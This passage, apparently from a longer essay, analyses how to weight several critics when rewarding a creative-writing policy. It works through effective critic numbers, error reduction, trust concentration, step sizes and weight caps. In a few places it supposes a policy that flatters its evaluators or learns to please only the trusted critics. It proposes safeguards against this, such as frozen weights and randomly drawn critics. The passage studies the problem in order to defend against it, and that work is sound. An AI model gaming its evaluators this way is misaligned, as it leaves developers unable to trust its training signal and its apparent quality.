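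A system can have a large pool of critics but give nearly all the weight to a few of them. The effective number of critics is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. The table shows this number for a pool of five.

| Largest weight | Each of the other four | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 5.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.15 | 4.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.025 | 1.2 |

Hao and Duan's simulation ended with weights close to those in the last row. If the critics' errors are independent and equally large on average, a weighted average of their scores is as reliable as a plain average of that many critics. With equal weights, the typical error in the combined score is 45% of a single critic's. With the weights in the last row it is 90%, so consulting the other four critics reduces the error by only 10%.

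Concentrating weight on one critic makes sense if she is much better than the rest. When averaging scores with independent errors, a critic should get 36 times another's weight if her typical error is one-sixth as large. Hao and Duan's rule doesn't test for this, because it is designed to do as well as the best single critic, and a combination might do better. The effective number of critics can also be too high. Twenty equally weighted peers from the same writing programme count as twenty, even if they all learned the same prejudices there.

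Concentrating trust in one critic also narrows what the policy writes. Suppose three of five critics prefer a sonnet to a free-verse poem by 0.5 points, and the other two prefer the free verse by the same amount. With equal weights, the sonnet leads by 0.1. Under the weak penalty used earlier (β = 0.1), an ideal policy that started with no preference between the two would write the sonnet 73% of the time. If one of the sonnet's supporters has a weight of 0.9 and the other four critics have 0.025 each, the lead grows to 0.45 and the policy writes the sonnet 99% of the time. The reward also includes 90% of any error in that critic's scores for sonnets.

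### Safeguards

The most direct protection is to learn critics' weights from evidence that the policy can't affect. Hao and Duan do this with radio measurements, and they prove that their rule tolerates some measurement errors. Their earlier version used customers' experience of the trained model, which a flattering policy could influence. One proposal for creative work is to set the weights using outside checks on human-written pieces and freeze them before training the policy. Another proposal is to hide critics' identities from the policy.

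Updating the weights in small steps, which Hao and Duan tested in their simulations, stops a few lucky votes from making a critic powerful, but a critic who becomes unreliable also loses trust slowly. For five critics and 500 rounds, their formula sets the step size at about 0.053. Suppose a trusted critic has ten times a rival's weight, and her average squared error becomes 0.2 higher than the rival's. By their bound, the rival could need up to 216 rounds to overtake her, which is over four years at their example pace of one round a week. A developer could make trust fall faster than it rises, but this would punish honest critics for bad luck and might give them a new reason to misreport.

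None of these studies tested a cap on any one critic's share of the weight, but its effect on concentration is easy to calculate. If no critic's weight can exceed c, the effective number of critics is at least 1/c, so a cap of 0.25 guarantees at least four. But under any cap below one half, a single critic can't outvote all the others when they agree. The pharmacist who is right when everyone else is wrong would lose again, however good his record. A developer has to decide whether the greater danger is that a trusted critic goes wrong or that the majority is already wrong.

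Choosing some critics at random would help with both problems. Hao and Duan tested a version that consults one randomly drawn critic per round. Critics with more weight are more likely to be drawn, but a minimum weight gives every critic a chance. The best critic's share reached nearly 80%, but this took 2,500 rounds.

A developer could go further and reserve a tenth of all comparisons for critics chosen at random, with equal odds, which nobody in these studies has tried. This would give demoted critics a chance to recover, and the random critics' votes could reveal a policy that had learned to please only the trusted ones. Suppose both groups at first prefer each new version of the policy to the previous one in 60% of comparisons. Some rounds later, the trusted critics prefer the newest version 75% of the time and the random critics 40%. If the random critics cast 100 votes each time, their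 20-point fall is nearly three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The trusted critics might have noticed an improvement that the others missed, but the developer would have good reason to read the poems before training further.
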